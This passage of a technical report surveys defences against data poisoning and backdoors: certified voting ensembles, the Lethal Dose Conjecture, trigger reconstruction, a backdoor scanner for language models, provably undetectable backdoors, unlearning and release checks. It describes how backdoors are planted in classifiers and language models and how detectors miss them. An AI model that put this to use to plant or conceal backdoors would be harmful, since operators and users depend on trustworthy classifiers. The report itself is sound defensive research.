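The learner picks the classifier with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned examples together, so its total can't exceed that of any other classifier f. The attacker raises f's total the most by making all pn poisoned examples copies of whichever example the filter accepts that gives f the highest loss. If f has an average loss of 0.02 on clean data and a loss of 0.5 on that example, 10% poison gives a bound of 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.07. The researchers search for the f that gives the lowest bound. The search also produces an attack, and the bound is tight if that attack does nearly as much damage as the bound allows.

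The bound holds only if the classifier's loss on clean training data is close to its loss on new inputs, and if the filter doesn't remove clean examples that matter much to the result. Its simplest form also requires a filter that the poison can't change. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang used filters based on distance from each class's average, and began with an "oracle" version that used the true averages. Real defenders have to estimate them from data that may contain poison.

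With poison equal to 30% of the clean data, the bound on error for telling handwritten 1s from 7s was 7% under the oracle filter, which uses averages from the clean data. When the filter used averages computed from the poisoned data, an attack raised the error to 40%, because the poison had shifted the averages enough to let through examples that the oracle would have rejected. With 5% poison or less, the filter that relied on poisoned averages still had a low error bound on this task.

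Even the oracle didn't protect the IMDB film reviews, where 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain almost 90,000 different words, many of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive, so an attacker has many ways to create poisoned data that passes the filter.

Calculating the bound requires the clean data, so an operator can't use it to certify a classifier trained on suspect data. Steinhardt and colleagues present it as a way to compare defences at the design stage. The bound also requires a convex loss, which rules out deep networks.

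### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a defence that works with deep networks and certifies individual predictions. The operator divides the training set into k non-overlapping parts, trains one model on each, and classifies each new input by a vote of the models.

A hash function decides which part each example goes into. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values, divided by k and used the remainder. The assignment must depend only on the example, so that an attacker who adds one example can't move the others. Training must also give the same model whenever it runs on the same part, so Levine and Feizi sorted the examples and fixed the random seeds.

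An inserted or deleted example then changes the contents of only one part, and can change at most one vote. Let n₁ be the number of votes for the winning class and n₂ the number for its closest rival. One changed vote can at most move from the winner to the rival, which reduces the lead by two. The prediction therefore can't change if the number of insertions and deletions is at most

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

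where the brackets mean rounding down. The term t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 if the winner would. (The method settles ties in favour of the class with the lower number.) With more than two classes, the operator calculates this for every rival and takes the smallest result.

Suppose that, of 250 models, 170 vote for "malicious", 60 for "harmless" and 20 for a third class. After 55 changes, the worst case is a tie at 115 votes each. The certificate is therefore 55 if ties go to "malicious". If they go to "harmless", it is (170 − 60 − 1)/2, which rounds down to 54.

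Replacing a training example counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may be in different parts. Changing a label also counts as two, since the hash may depend on the label. In the worked example, either certificate covers up to 27 replacements.

The operator can calculate the certificate without a clean training set. If the training set contains 40 inserted examples and a prediction has a certificate of 55, the same models trained without those examples would have made the same prediction. This also holds for a backdoor, as long as the operator calculates the certificate for the input with the trigger. The prediction may still be wrong, because the certificate rules out only errors that the poison caused.

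### Certificates and accuracy

The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German road signs. The last column is the largest number of insertions and deletions for which at least half of all test images are both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Models | Training images per model | Accuracy without poison | Changes tolerated for half the test images |
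|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | None |
| GTSRB | 50 | About 780 | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | About 390 | 55.9% | 4 |

The certificate can't exceed half the number of models, so an operator wants many models, but adding models leaves less data for each. This hardly matters on MNIST, where models trained on only 20 digits were right about half the time but their combined vote was right 93% of the time. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 models to 250 reduced accuracy and the certificate because the models disagreed more. Ordinary networks in Han and colleagues' experiments reached about 95% on CIFAR-10, so using even 50 models gives up a lot of accuracy for protection against nine added images.

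Training takes less computation than one might expect from the number of models, because the operator trains each model on only a small part of the data. The 50 CIFAR-10 models took about 75 minutes in total to train on one graphics processor, and the 3,000 MNIST models took 13 to 14 hours. The operator can also train them in parallel. Using the models may take more computation than training them, since every model has to process every new input.

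Levine and Feizi also developed a version for attackers who can change labels but not images. Each model can then learn features from all the images without labels, and needs labels only from its own part of the data. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89.0% and the certificate rose to 392 changed labels. This version suits an operator worried about dishonest labellers, but it gives no guarantee against anyone who can add or alter images.

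### Larger datasets and later improvements

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested the method on a low-resolution version of ImageNet with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A single network classified 52.5% of test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 35.9% with three voting networks and 18.3% with sixteen. Even a unanimous vote of sixteen can't certify a prediction against more than eight changes to the training data. Making the networks narrower cut the total training time from 5.3 hours to 2.9, but sixteen networks still took roughly six to eight times as long as one to classify the test set.

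Voting among networks often protected against far more poisoned images than the certificate guaranteed. Wang and Feizi planted a backdoor triggered by a black square. With 32 poisoned images, the attack worked 70% of the time against a single network and 23% of the time against a vote of sixteen. With 384, it worked more than 97% of the time against both. When the trigger was a single black pixel, an attack with 3,843 poisoned images worked 81% of the time against one network and 2% of the time against sixteen.

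One poisoned example is usually not enough to change a model's vote, though the certificate assumes it is. If an attack needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples, splitting the data among sixteen models leaves each model with only a sixteenth of the poisoned examples. That protection disappears when the attacker can supply enough of them for most of the models.

Researchers have improved the certificates in several ways. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) trains models on overlapping sets of examples, in an arrangement that makes the certificates larger. Run-Off Election holds a second vote between the two leading classes. Temporal Aggregation trains models on data from different periods and certifies predictions against attacks that start too late or don't last long enough to change them, which could be useful for a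 filter that retrains every week.

The largest change of approach is in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026), which calculates how many labels an attacker would have to change to alter each model's vote, instead of assuming that one is enough. In one test on CIFAR-10, the median certificate among correctly classified images was 219 changed labels with 10 models and 173 with 1,000. Levine and Feizi had already reached 392 with 1,000 models of another type, but the newer result shows that an operator may not need hundreds of models.

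Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that a single model trained on all the labels could have better certified accuracy than a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data. But their main results are for infinitely wide networks, which real networks only approximate, and apply only to attacks that change labels. For attacks that insert examples, they describe methods that split the data as the state of the art.

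These methods also need plenty of data. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies classifiers for items connected in a network. When both labels and connections were open to attack, there were so few of them that the researchers could split the data into only about 10 parts. This left almost no usable certificate against even one poisoned label or connection.

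### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The results for MNIST and CIFAR-10 suggest that tolerance to poison depends on how little data a task needs. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, turned this into a general claim. Suppose that the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify a particular input reliably. The conjecture is that with a training set of N examples, no defence can tolerate more poisoned examples than the order of

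$$\frac{N}{n}$$

The limit is stated only up to a constant factor, which may differ between tasks. If learning to classify a picture takes 1,000 examples and the training set has 50,000, the limit would be a modest multiple or fraction of 50.

One case the researchers proved shows where the limit comes from. In it, a learner can already tell apart 100 equally common kinds of object and only has to learn their names. It needs on the order of 100 examples to have a good chance of seeing any given kind. An attacker can swap the names of two kinds by relabelling about 2% of the training set, and no learner can then tell the poisoned data from clean data in which the names really are reversed. With 1,000 kinds, the learner needs ten times as many examples and the attacker has to relabel only 0.2%.

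If the conjecture is true, voting among separate models is close to the best possible defence. An operator could divide N examples into N/n parts, each just large enough to train an accurate model, and the certificates would be on the order of N/n. Stronger protection would require models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding more variety to the training images, which let each model learn from fewer originals. The certificates roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on the road signs, with similar accuracy.

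A pretrained model can also reduce how much new data a classifier needs, and so raise the number of poisoned examples it can tolerate. But the certificate then covers only the new data. If someone poisoned the pretrained model, every voter built on it could share the same backdoor.

The conjecture remains unproved in general, but Wang and colleagues proved it for the naming task, a task that requires pure memorisation, and classes that form round, normally distributed clouds of points. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates the strength of attacks on overall accuracy. The conjecture lets the attacker choose different poison for each test input, whereas a real attacker must use the same poisoned training set against all of them. Levine and Feizi's certified accuracy figures are conservative for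 the same reason.

The conjecture is compatible with the finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor regardless of the amount of clean data, because that experiment used ordinary training. The conjecture describes the best possible defence, which would tolerate more poisoned data as the training set grows. It also applies to each input separately, whereas Kearns and Li's limit on malicious errors concerns average error.

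### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect the outcome of training. Its original purpose is to stop people from working out whose data a model learned from. A common method for neural networks caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise before every adjustment of the weights. In the simplest form of the guarantee, changing one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. For m poisoned examples, the limit becomes

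$$\Pr(\text{error after poisoning}) \le e^{m\varepsilon}\,\Pr(\text{error without poisoning})$$

With ε = 0.1 and 10 poisoned examples, an error that had a 1% chance without poisoning could have at most a 2.7% chance. With 32 examples, the limit is about 25%, and with 50 it exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. A smaller ε would extend the protection to more poisoned examples, but it requires more noise, which usually lowers accuracy. Capping the gradients may still weaken an attack beyond that point, but the size of this effect can't be derived from the proof.

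### Certificates against realistic attacks

There is little sign that anyone uses certified training in a deployed classifier. Most of the tests above used small research datasets and modest image networks. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes a test on a larger scale, using a vote among 20 copies of a language model with about a billion parameters. An attack that altered 10% of the fine-tuning data succeeded between 9% and 47% of the time against a single model, but at most 3% of the time against the vote. This result is encouraging, but it was measured against only one attack, and the certificates guaranteed much less protection.

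The certificates for image classifiers are too small to cover the attacks described earlier. Gradient matching on CIFAR-10 altered 500 images, which counts as 1,000 changes, while the best result in Levine and Feizi's table certifies half the test images against only nine changes. To certify a malware detector against Severi and colleagues' 6,000 poisoned files, an operator would need at least 12,000 models, each trained on no more than 50 of the 600,000 files. Models trained on so few files would probably disagree too much for the vote to certify anything.

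Safety classifiers may be a more promising case. Bowers and colleagues planted a backdoor by adding 32 training examples. If 90% of the models agreed on a prompt, 82 models would be enough to certify the result against 32 insertions, even if ties went to the other label. Splitting their largest training set among 82 models would leave about 400 examples for each. That might be enough to fine-tune a capable language model, but none of these studies tested this. The operator would also have to run all 82 models on every prompt, although the models could share most of their parameters.

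Certificates would be more useful if operators also controlled who can contribute. An operator could assign examples to parts by the account that submitted them, so that all of a spammer's false reports from one account went to the same model. The proof works the same way, but a certificate of 55 would then cover 55 malicious accounts, however many examples each one sent. This is an inference from the method, not a tested system, and the protection would fail if an attacker could easily open new accounts.

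## Testing and repairing a trained classifier

Certified training helps only operators that train their own classifiers. Many operators instead receive a finished model, or no longer have the data used to train an older one. They have to look for a backdoor in the model itself, usually without knowing the trigger or the label it produces.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, treats a backdoor as a shortcut. A small patch can move almost any input into the attacker's class, while moving inputs into an ordinary class should take a larger change. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) divides the method into three steps:

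1. Pick a label and search for the smallest change that makes the classifier give that label to inputs from the other classes.
2. Repeat the search for every label.
3. Check whether one label needs a much smaller change than the rest. If so, treat it as the attacker's label and the change as an approximation of the trigger.

For images, the search needs a set D of clean pictures. It looks for a mask m and a pattern p that minimise

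$$\sum_{x \in D} \ell\big(c, f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot p)\big) + \lambda \lVert m\rVert_1$$

Here c is the label under test, the mask m sets how much of each pixel to replace, p gives the new pixel values, and ⊙ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The last term penalises large masks.

To decide whether a mask is abnormally small, the defender calculates an anomaly index. If s_c is the size of the mask for label c and s̃ is the median size over all labels, the index is

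$$\frac{|s_c - \tilde{s}|}{1.4826 \times \text{median}_k\,|s_k - \tilde{s}|}$$

Suppose the median mask in a ten-class classifier covers 60 pixels, and the median distance from that figure is 5 pixels. A 12-pixel mask has an index of 48/7.4, or about 6.5, while a 50-pixel mask has an index of 1.3. According to *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), an index above 2 indicates a backdoor with 95% confidence.

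That confidence is too high for a whole model, because the defender tests every label. If mask sizes in a clean ten-class model were independent and normally distributed, the chance of at least one falling that far below the median would be about 21%.

The index is also useless for a classifier with only two labels, such as "malicious" and "harmless". The two masks are equally far from their median, so the index is always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, however small one of them is. An operator of a spam filter or malware detector would need another standard, such as mask sizes from similar, trusted classifiers.

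Some triggers don't fit the method's assumption. *LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) points out that a mask can't capture a trigger that slightly warps the whole image. A trigger that works on only one class of input may also escape, since the search looks for a change that works on every class. *BadEncoder* (2021) reports that Neural Cleanse missed backdoors that classifiers had inherited from a pretrained image model.

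Neural Cleanse can also fail on ordinary patches, the kind of backdoor it was designed to find. *Pick your Poison* describes searches that got stuck on poor solutions and missed these backdoors. It also describes small changes that made models assign images to classes with no backdoor. For one CIFAR-10 model, the reconstructed "trigger" for the aeroplane class looked like an aeroplane.

### Reading a backdoor from the weights

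Arazzi and Nocera's own detector, LoRAcle, looks at how much a network has to change to favour each class. For every class, the auditor freezes the network's weights W and trains a small add-on, called a low-rank adapter, which changes them by ΔW. The auditor then measures the relative size of the change and how well it lines up with the existing weights:

$$E = \frac{\lVert \Delta W\rVert}{\lVert W\rVert}, \qquad C = \frac{\langle W, \Delta W\rangle}{\lVert W\rVert\,\lVert \Delta W\rVert}$$

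If the network already contains a shortcut to a class, E should be unusually low and C unusually high. The auditor measures both once with clean images and once with artificial images generated from the model. If both runs point to the same class, the auditor names it, and otherwise draws up a shortlist.

Arazzi and Nocera tested detectors on backdoored networks trained on four image sets. The backdoor triggers were a small patch, a faint pattern blended into the whole image, and a warp of the image. The detector LoRAcle ranked the attacker's target class first in 86.7% of cases, compared with 80.0% for MM-BD, 79.6% for K-Arm and 35.1% for Neural Cleanse.

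These figures measure how often a detector picks the right class in a model that has a backdoor. An auditor also needs to know how often it raises a false alarm. LoRAcle did so in 12 of 48 clean models (25%), where its two runs agreed on a class. The rate was 41.7% for models with ten classes and 8.3% for those with more. With two classes, the runs would agree half the time if each guessed, so LoRAcle is probably a poor way to decide whether a two-class model such as a malware detector has a backdoor.

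The main test also used an unusually high poisoning rate of 20%. When Arazzi and Nocera reduced it to 1% on CIFAR-10, LoRAcle's shortlist contained the attacker's class only 42% of the time. The shortlists averaged about three of the ten classes, so random guessing would have succeeded about 30% of the time. The backdoors in Bowers and colleagues' safety classifiers required poisoning an even smaller share of the data.

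Clean-label poisoning was harder still. Against the Narcissus backdoor, both runs identified the wrong class on three of four types of network. The shortlist included the right class on three of the four. Arazzi and Nocera propose repairing the listed classes one at a time to see which repair stops the attack, but it isn't clear how an auditor could tell, since their scenario assumes the auditor can't trigger the backdoor.

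### Microsoft's scanner for language models

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft for language models whose weights are available. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, and the scanner uses this to recover them. The auditor gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message and lets it continue, repeating this under 510 sampling settings. The output often includes whole poisoned examples with the trigger in them.

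The scanner collects strings that recur in this output as possible triggers. It ranks a string highly if the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and if the string makes the output more predictable and different from what the model would otherwise write. Finally, it adds the ten highest-ranked strings to ordinary prompts to see whether any changes the model's behaviour.

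The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model write one fixed sentence and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence.

The auditor doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because part of it often sets off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. But an attacker can train a model to ignore phrases that resemble the trigger, as Bowers and colleagues did by adding correctly labelled questions that contained such phrases.

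Bullwinkel and colleagues tested mainly fixed triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a small outside check of the scanner's premise on a model whose backdoor responded to an obsessive interest in a fictional series. Only one of 512 short samples was related to the backdoor, and that sample wouldn't have activated it. The check used a single sampling setting and didn't run the whole scanner, but it suggests that a backdoor triggered by a topic may leak too rarely for this approach to work.

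None of these tests involved a classifier. A safety classifier built on a language model might also leak its poisoned examples, but its normal output is only a label, so a drop in unpredictability would be less informative. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a classifier can contain a backdoor that no practical test can detect. Their attacker is a company that trains a classifier for a client. It controls all of the training, so it is much more powerful than someone who only contributes examples. In their example, a bank outsources its loan classifier, and the supplier can then sell applicants a service that changes a few insignificant digits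 of an application so that the bank approves it.

One method of planting a backdoor works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The supplier adds a component that treats some low-order digits of the input as a signature on the rest and overrides the classifier's output if the signature is valid. Finding an input that triggers the backdoor without the key would require forging a signature. The proof that this is hard assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It applies only to tests that send inputs and read the outputs, because someone who inspected the network might recognise the signature check.

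The other construction also resists inspection of the weights and the training data, but the proof covers only certain networks with one hidden layer. In the main version, the first layer's weights are random numbers that training doesn't change. The supplier uses clean data and the agreed algorithm, but draws these numbers from a distribution that hides a secret direction. Adding a small change in that direction to an input flips the classifier's decision. Distinguishing these weights from ordinary random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. However, anyone who sees an input before and after the change can work out the secret direction and reuse it.

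*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the idea to deep networks whose first layer is fixed and random and whose later layers meet certain restrictions. The backdoor makes very different inputs produce almost the same output.

All these attackers tamper with the model or its random numbers and don't need to poison any data. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that data poisoning would leave traces that methods such as spectral signatures could find. Those methods missed several of the attacks described earlier, but these practical failures don't prove that detection is impossible. The theorem is therefore a reason not to rely on an audit of a model from an untrusted supplier, but it doesn't show that an outsider who plants a few hundred examples can escape every test.

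### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

An operator may be able to remove a backdoor that it can't detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that gets 15% of sums wrong. To find x + y, a user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. Each query is random, so planting a wrong answer for x + y doesn't help an attacker. If the errors were independent, all three results would be right about 61% of the time, and a majority vote over many values of u would almost always be right.

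They proved that similar methods work on classifiers and other models if the true labels nearly follow certain simple rules, such as a linear function or a shallow decision tree. The proof depends only on the task, so it holds however maliciously the supplier built the model. But whether a prompt is harmful probably doesn't follow a rule that simple, and the researchers call their evidence preliminary.

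A cruder approach, discussed in the 2022 paper, is for the operator to add random noise to several copies of each input and average the predictions. This cancels a trigger that is small compared with the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and too much noise makes the classifier too inaccurate to use. A supplier could also prove mathematically that it followed the agreed training procedure, but the client would have to make sure that the random numbers used in training were truly random. Such a proof would suit a client who buys only computing power, but not one who relies on the supplier's expertise.

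### Repairing a model without its original data

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model on clean examples, which often weakens a backdoor. But Wang and colleagues reported that their backdoor largely survived, and the repair in *GARD* worked much less well when the clean set contained one poisoned picture. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 how a malicious supplier could rebuild any network so that it behaves exactly as before but standard fine-tuning doesn't change its weights.

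If Neural Cleanse has reconstructed a trigger, the operator can repair the classifier by stamping the trigger on clean examples, keeping their true labels and fine-tuning on them, as *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) explains. LoRAcle does much the same but trains only a small adapter. The operator can also prune the classifier by removing neurons that contribute little on clean inputs but may carry the backdoor.

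Arazzi and Nocera compared five repair methods, giving each method clean data equal in size to 5% of the training set. The table shows the results averaged over their backdoored image classifiers.

| Method | How it repairs the network | Mean attack success rate | Median attack success rate | Accuracy on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | Searches for triggers that still work and trains against them | 8.3% | 5.6% | 54.6% |
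| NAD | Trains it to imitate a fine-tuned copy | 12.7% | 9.8% | 64.5% |
| Fine-Pruning | Removes neurons, then fine-tunes | 32.6% | 12.8% | 72.6% |
| ANP | Removes neurons that are sensitive to small changes | 32.2% | 9.3% | 76.9% |
| LoRAcle | Trains an adapter against a reconstructed trigger, or on clean data | 19.9% | 9.7% | 78.2% |

The medians are fairly close, so the higher means come from a minority of models in which the backdoor survived. LoRAcle's figures include only models in which it identified the right class, and its inventors ran the comparison themselves.

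Repairing a clean model as a precaution can make it less accurate. I-BAU and NAD reduced the accuracy of clean CIFAR-10 models by between 20 and 31 percentage points on average. The 12 clean models that LoRAcle wrongly flagged lost an average of 2.7 points. LoRAcle's repair was unstable, however, against one stealthy trigger that covered the whole image. The attack success rate swung between 0 and 100% as the repair continued, so stopping at the wrong moment would have left the backdoor fully working.

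### Removing poison that the operator has found

An operator that still has the training data and knows which examples are poisoned can delete them and retrain from scratch. Machine unlearning is meant to achieve roughly the same result by adjusting the finished model, which takes less computation. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested several practical methods for deep networks and found that the methods failed against several types of poisoning. They concluded that unlearning currently offers little benefit over retraining.

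*MUBox* (2025) assumes that the operator has identified all the poison, either flipped labels or a backdoor. It reports that the success of repairs varied considerably with the attack and its settings. One method could no longer preserve accuracy when the number of flipped labels rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

Usually the operator has found only some of the poison. Retraining without those examples is then not a reliable standard, because the remaining poison can plant the same error again, as *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) explains. Bowers and colleagues' backdoor needed about 32 examples, so if an attacker planted 100 and the operator deleted 60, the remaining 40 would probably still backdoor the retrained classifier. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) adds that repair gets harder as the identified share of the poison falls.

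Some methods try to generalise from the known poisoned examples. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) reports that its method removed poison more effectively than an earlier one and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes a way to trace one misclassified input to the training examples responsible for the error and retrain without them. This would be useful after an incident, when investigators know of an error but don't know which data was poisoned.

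An operator can repair a classifier without identifying the poisoned examples by retraining it on a trusted copy of the data from before the attacker's first contribution. This removes undiscovered poison too, but it also discards every honest example collected since then. It works only if the operator has the date right and any pretrained model underneath the classifier is clean. Retraining this way is probably the best repair for a small spam filter. For a large model, the cost may be the main obstacle.

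### Release checks and rollback

Microsoft also recommends evaluating models before release, monitoring them in use and fixing problems quickly. It doesn't measure how well these steps work against poisoning, so the assessments in the table are inferences from how the attacks work.

| Check | Would it expose a gradual shift? | Would it expose a backdoor? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing a new version with the last one on a fixed test set | Often not, because each change is small | No, unless the set contains the trigger |
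| Comparing it with a much older version on the same set | Yes, if the set covers the affected inputs | No, unless the set contains the trigger |
| Monitoring errors by source and subgroup | Yes, if reviewers supply correct labels | Only after the attacker uses it and someone finds the errors |
| Releasing the new version to a few users first | Rarely | Only if the attacker uses it during the trial |
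| Running an older version alongside the new one | Yes, if the older version predates the shift | Yes, once the attacker uses it, if the older version is clean |

Suppose an operator blocks any release that is more than one percentage point less accurate than the last. A filter that loses 0.3 points with each weekly release will always pass, yet lose six points in 20 weeks. The operator therefore needs to keep an old version as a fixed reference. It should also compare results for each subgroup, using enough examples to distinguish a real change from chance. A rise from two errors to five among 100 messages could easily be chance, while a rise from 20 to 50 among 1,000 probably isn't.

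Users complain when a classifier blocks legitimate inputs, so monitoring reveals those errors more readily than harmful inputs that got through. To find the harmful ones, reviewers have to check a sample of what the classifier accepted. If one accepted input in 10,000 carries a trigger, a random sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including one. Grouping known errors by sender, file type or shared features may reveal a trigger sooner.

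A staged release limits the damage from conspicuous errors. It would probably have reduced the number of customers affected when Microsoft's antivirus software quarantined printer code in 2013. But an attacker with a backdoor can wait until the release is complete before triggering it.

Running the old and new versions of a detector side by side is more promising against backdoors. An analyst can examine any file that the old version blocks and the new one passes, and malware with a newly planted trigger should be among those files. This takes about twice as much computation, and most disagreements will not come from poisoning, since retraining is meant to change some verdicts.

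Rolling back to an earlier version of the classifier removes a recent backdoor at once, but the next retraining will restore the backdoor unless the operator also removes the poisoned data. After a gradual attack, there may be no obvious version to return to. The older classifier will also miss newer evasion tricks, so the operator can't leave it in place for long while cleaning the data.
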